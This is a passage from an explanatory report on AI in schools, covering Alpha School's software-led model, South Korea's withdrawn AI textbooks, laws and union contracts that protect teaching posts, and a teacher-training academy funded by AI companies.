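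Carl Hendrick, Alpha's chief learning scientist, makes the best case for the model. He argues that many children do not have a good teacher, and that the quality of teaching often varies more within a school than between schools. A company can improve software for every pupil at once, but "you can't scale good teaching". This is a serious argument for using software to teach pupils who would otherwise get poor lessons, but a weaker one for replacing good teachers. Bad software can also spread as easily as good software. Former employees told 404 Media that Alpha's AI had produced faulty lesson plans, which sometimes did "more harm than good", according to internal documents.

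#### How much of it is a language model?

AI does less at Alpha than the phrase "AI tutor" suggests. MacKenzie Price, the school's co-founder, told Krudy and Miller in *Can AI Teach a Day's Lessons in Two Hours?* that it uses AI for personalised lesson plans and assessments, "not chatbots". Joe Liemandt, a software billionaire who also leads the school, thinks 90% of pupils would use a chatbot to cheat.

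Hecker (2025) works out the parts from an interview with Liemandt:

- **TimeBack** is the platform that decides what each pupil does next. It brings together Alpha's own apps and other companies' products, such as Math Academy.
- **Incept** uses a language model to write lessons and questions, mostly as variations on templates.
- **A monitoring system**, which Hecker also describes as based on a language model, watches video of pupils at work and looks for signs that they are guessing or have stopped paying attention.

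Until recently, Alpha taught maths with IXL and science with Khan Academy, two widely used practice programs, according to Pershmail's *Alpha School is Built Different*. Much of its record therefore comes from conventional software that adjusts to a pupil's answers, combined with rewards and adult attention. Liemandt says motivation is 90% of the solution and technology 10%. If he is right, the school has given its most important work to the guides rather than to software.

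The AI parts are also expensive for now. Going by Liemandt's remarks, Hecker estimates spending on language models at around $10,000 per pupil per month, which would be more than the fees. Liemandt expects the cost to fall far enough to put the system on a tablet costing less than $1,000. That version, or the virtual schools that Hecker prices at $5,000 to $15,000 a year, would threaten ordinary teaching posts much more than a campus with five pupils per guide would.

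#### Where Alpha stands now

By autumn 2026 Alpha had about 1,500 pupils on roughly 50 campuses. More than 2,600 pupils in public schools in Texas and South Carolina also use its platform. Houston's school district is trying it at two schools. The district's superintendent, Mike Miles, said pupils there spent more time on the apps than planned and had less time for other activities, but he still wants AI to be part of what the district offers.

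Most officials who considered the model for a charter school rejected it. Price said in March 2026 that Alpha had applied in at least ten states, and only Arizona had approved it. In all six states whose records The Texas Tribune and ProPublica reviewed, officials worried about how the role of teachers would change. A Utah official feared that the adults would be more like "a life coach".

Texas rejected Alpha's charter application in 2025 but then let most of its private campuses in the state join a voucher programme, which uses public funds to help pay private school fees. The office that runs the programme checks whether a school operates in Texas, is accredited, has been open for two years and gives annual standardised tests, but not whether people or software teach the lessons. A state can therefore have a demanding rule about teaching in one programme and fund the same model through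 another.

### South Korea's AI textbooks

South Korea tried to change the teacher's role nationwide without proposing to remove the teacher. In 2023 its education ministry announced AI digital textbooks that would adapt to each pupil. The Asia Business Daily's *Introduction of AI Digital Textbooks from 2025... Full Subject Utilization by 2028* describes the dashboard the ministry promised teachers, which would show how each pupil and class was doing and who needed support.

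South Korean authorities said that AI textbooks would reduce teachers' workload. World Education Blog's *AI textbooks to arrive in Korea* (2025) says that the change required teachers to become facilitators of learning and teach less themselves. The government planned to provide 1,200 "digital tutors" to support the change and to spend $760 million over three years on training teachers to use digital technology.

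At the first public demonstration, in December 2024, people raised concerns that the textbooks would be a burden in class and that few would use them, according to The Asia Business Daily's *First Physical Reveal of AI Digital Textbook*. In January 2025 the ministry replaced its plan for compulsory use with a voluntary trial year. The textbooks first reached schools that March, for maths, English and computer science.

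Rest of World, a news site that covers technology outside the West, interviewed teachers and pupils about what followed. Lee Hyun-joon, a high school maths teacher, found it hard to monitor pupils' progress with the textbooks, although the dashboard was meant for that, and thought their quality was poor. A pupil on Jeju Island said that technical problems had delayed all his classes and that the lessons did not match his level. Other teachers complained of more work. But Kim Cha-myung, an elementary school teacher, said the textbooks saved him time and helped struggling pupils.

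Both sides blamed the rush. Kang Kyung-sook, a member of parliament who opposed the programme, compared the schedule with that of an ordinary textbook:

| Stage | Printed textbook | AI textbook |
|---|---|---|
| Development | 18 months | 12 months |
| Review | 9 months | 3 months |
| Preparation for use | 6 months | 3 months |

On 4 August 2025, after one semester of use, South Korea's National Assembly stripped AI textbooks of their official textbook status. Choi (2025), in *South Korea pulls plug on AI textbooks*, reports that the new law limits the term "textbook" to printed books and e-books and excludes "learning support software using intelligent information technology". Schools could still use the software as supplementary material, but they lost financial support for subscriptions. The share of schools using it fell from 37% in the first semester to 19% in the second.

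Politics sped up the reversal. The textbooks were a flagship policy of President Yoon Suk Yeol, who lost office in April 2025, and his successor had campaigned against them. Nobody ran a pilot that might have shown whether such software can help teachers, so the episode does not prove that it can't. The evidence from teachers is limited to a handful of interviews and is mixed.

In July 2026 a Seoul court dismissed a challenge by two publishers, Chunjae and YBM, to the decision to let schools choose (이데일리, *'AIDT' 선택 도입 취소소송 1심 각하…발행사들 "항소 검토*, 2026). Education technology companies have laid off developers and cut back on hiring and new investment, according to a Korean newspaper report from late November (박, *AI교육 외치는 정부, 에듀테크는 푸대접*, 2026).

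The job losses reporters have documented in South Korea are therefore among the people who made the AI, not the teachers meant to use it. Alpha did not replace existing teachers with software either, because it opened its schools without teachers. Neither is a case of an ordinary school cutting teaching posts or enlarging classes in 2026 because AI had saved time. Such a case would be hard to spot, because a school that leaves a post unfilled can truthfully blame its budget or a shortage of applicants, even if AI made the vacancy easier to manage.

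### What the rules protect

Some rules against replacing teachers keep a qualified person in a post, others keep a person in charge of a decision, and others give teachers a say before anything changes.

#### A qualified person in the post

In 2024, California passed AB 2370, which requires the instructor of record for a community college course to be a person who meets the state's minimum qualifications for teaching staff. A college therefore cannot list a chatbot or an unqualified assistant as the instructor.

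The law requires a qualified instructor for each course but does not set a minimum for how much of the teaching that person must do. Software could explain the material and draft the feedback while the instructor remains responsible for the course. The law also does not limit how many students an instructor can have, so a college could assign more students to each one. It does not protect the number of teaching posts at a college, and it does not cover schools.

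England has an older rule of this kind. With some exceptions, the Education (Specified Work) Regulations 2012 allow only qualified teachers and people working under their direction to plan lessons, teach them and assess pupils. The regulations count teaching by computer as teaching. They apply to council-maintained schools but not to academies, which are state-funded schools outside council control and include most secondary schools. Even in a council-maintained school, the cover supervisor in the maths department might be within the rules if a qualified teacher directed the work.

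#### A person in charge of the decision

The European Union's AI Act classes some educational AI systems as high-risk, including those that decide admissions, evaluate what pupils have learned, judge what level of education someone should receive or watch for cheating in tests. Schools may still use these systems, but their suppliers must manage risks, document how the systems work and design them so that people can oversee them. Schools must assign that oversight to people with the training and authority to do it. Under the Act, these people should also be aware of automation bias.

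Most of these duties were to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, and negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states later agreed to move the date to 2 December 2027. Until then, a school that uses AI to mark work has to rely mainly on data protection law and national rules.

The Act protects pupils from unchecked machine judgements but does much less to protect the teacher's job. A tool that only drafts lesson plans is not on the high-risk list, although teachers may build much of their skill through planning. One trained person could also oversee the marking for several classes whose teachers once did it themselves. Tutors approved three-quarters of LearnLM's messages unchanged, which shows that oversight can sometimes involve little work.

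England's Department for Education relies on policy instead of a law about AI. Its policy paper on generative AI says the tools can make written tasks quicker but cannot replace the judgement and subject knowledge of a human expert. The person who produces a document, and the school or other organisation they work for, remain responsible for it. But a teacher can be responsible for a great deal that a model wrote, and the paper does not set a minimum number of teachers or a maximum class size.

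#### A say before anything changes

The National Education Association, the largest American teaching union, adopted a policy statement on AI in July 2024. It says that AI should not displace or damage the connection between pupils and educators, and that educators should take part in decisions about which tools schools adopt. That connection is central to the dispute about Alpha, where the adults spend their time on relationships but no longer teach the subject. A supporter of Alpha could argue that this strengthens the connection, while the union would presumably answer that teaching a child fractions is a large part of the connection.

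A union's statement binds no employer, so its effect depends on what local unions win in their contracts. Teachers in San Francisco, who went on strike in February 2026, bargained over AI as well as pay and health insurance. The exact wording of such a clause matters more than whether a contract mentions AI:

| If the contract says the employer must... | Teachers can... | The employer can still... |
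|---|---|---|
| Tell the union before introducing an AI tool | Object in time | Go ahead |
| Negotiate over its effects | Ask for training, time or limits | Refuse some requests |
| Not lay off teachers because of AI | Challenge a dismissal | Leave a vacancy unfilled |
| Keep classes below a set size | Challenge a merged class | Change what the teacher does |

The third clause, which sounds the strongest, would not have saved the post in the maths department, because nobody there lost their job. An ordinary limit on class size or teaching hours, though unrelated to AI, might have protected the post better by stopping the school from merging the classes or adding them to the other five teachers' timetables. To stop the school from using the cover supervisor, the contract would also need to specify who may teach.

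### A training academy with AI companies' money

The American Federation of Teachers, one of the two large American teachers' unions, has tried to gain influence by working with AI companies. In July 2025 it announced the National Academy for AI Instruction, a training centre in New York with $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The academy aims to train 400,000 teachers over five years.

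Critics see a conflict of interest because the companies are paying to train the people who will use their products. A union that takes their money may find it harder to tell members that a product is useless or to bargain for strict limits on it. Teachers may also trust a tool more when they first encounter it at their own union's academy. Both effects would help the companies even if they did not dictate any lessons.

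The union's president, Randi Weingarten, replies that AI is coming into classrooms anyway and that teachers should help decide how schools use it. She has compared the academy to the training centres that the carpenters' union runs with help from its industry. Without the academy, teachers might get training that the companies design and run by themselves, or none at all. Axios cites a Gallup study from May 2026 in which only 18% of American public school teachers had received any formal guidance from administrators on using AI tools.

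The comparison with carpenters is only partly reassuring. A company that makes saws gains when more carpenters have work, so its interests are much the same as their union's. An AI company can sell to schools whether they employ more teachers or fewer. The teachers' union therefore needs to be free to teach its members when not to use the tools, and its local branches still have to bargain over posts, class sizes and hours, which training cannot protect.
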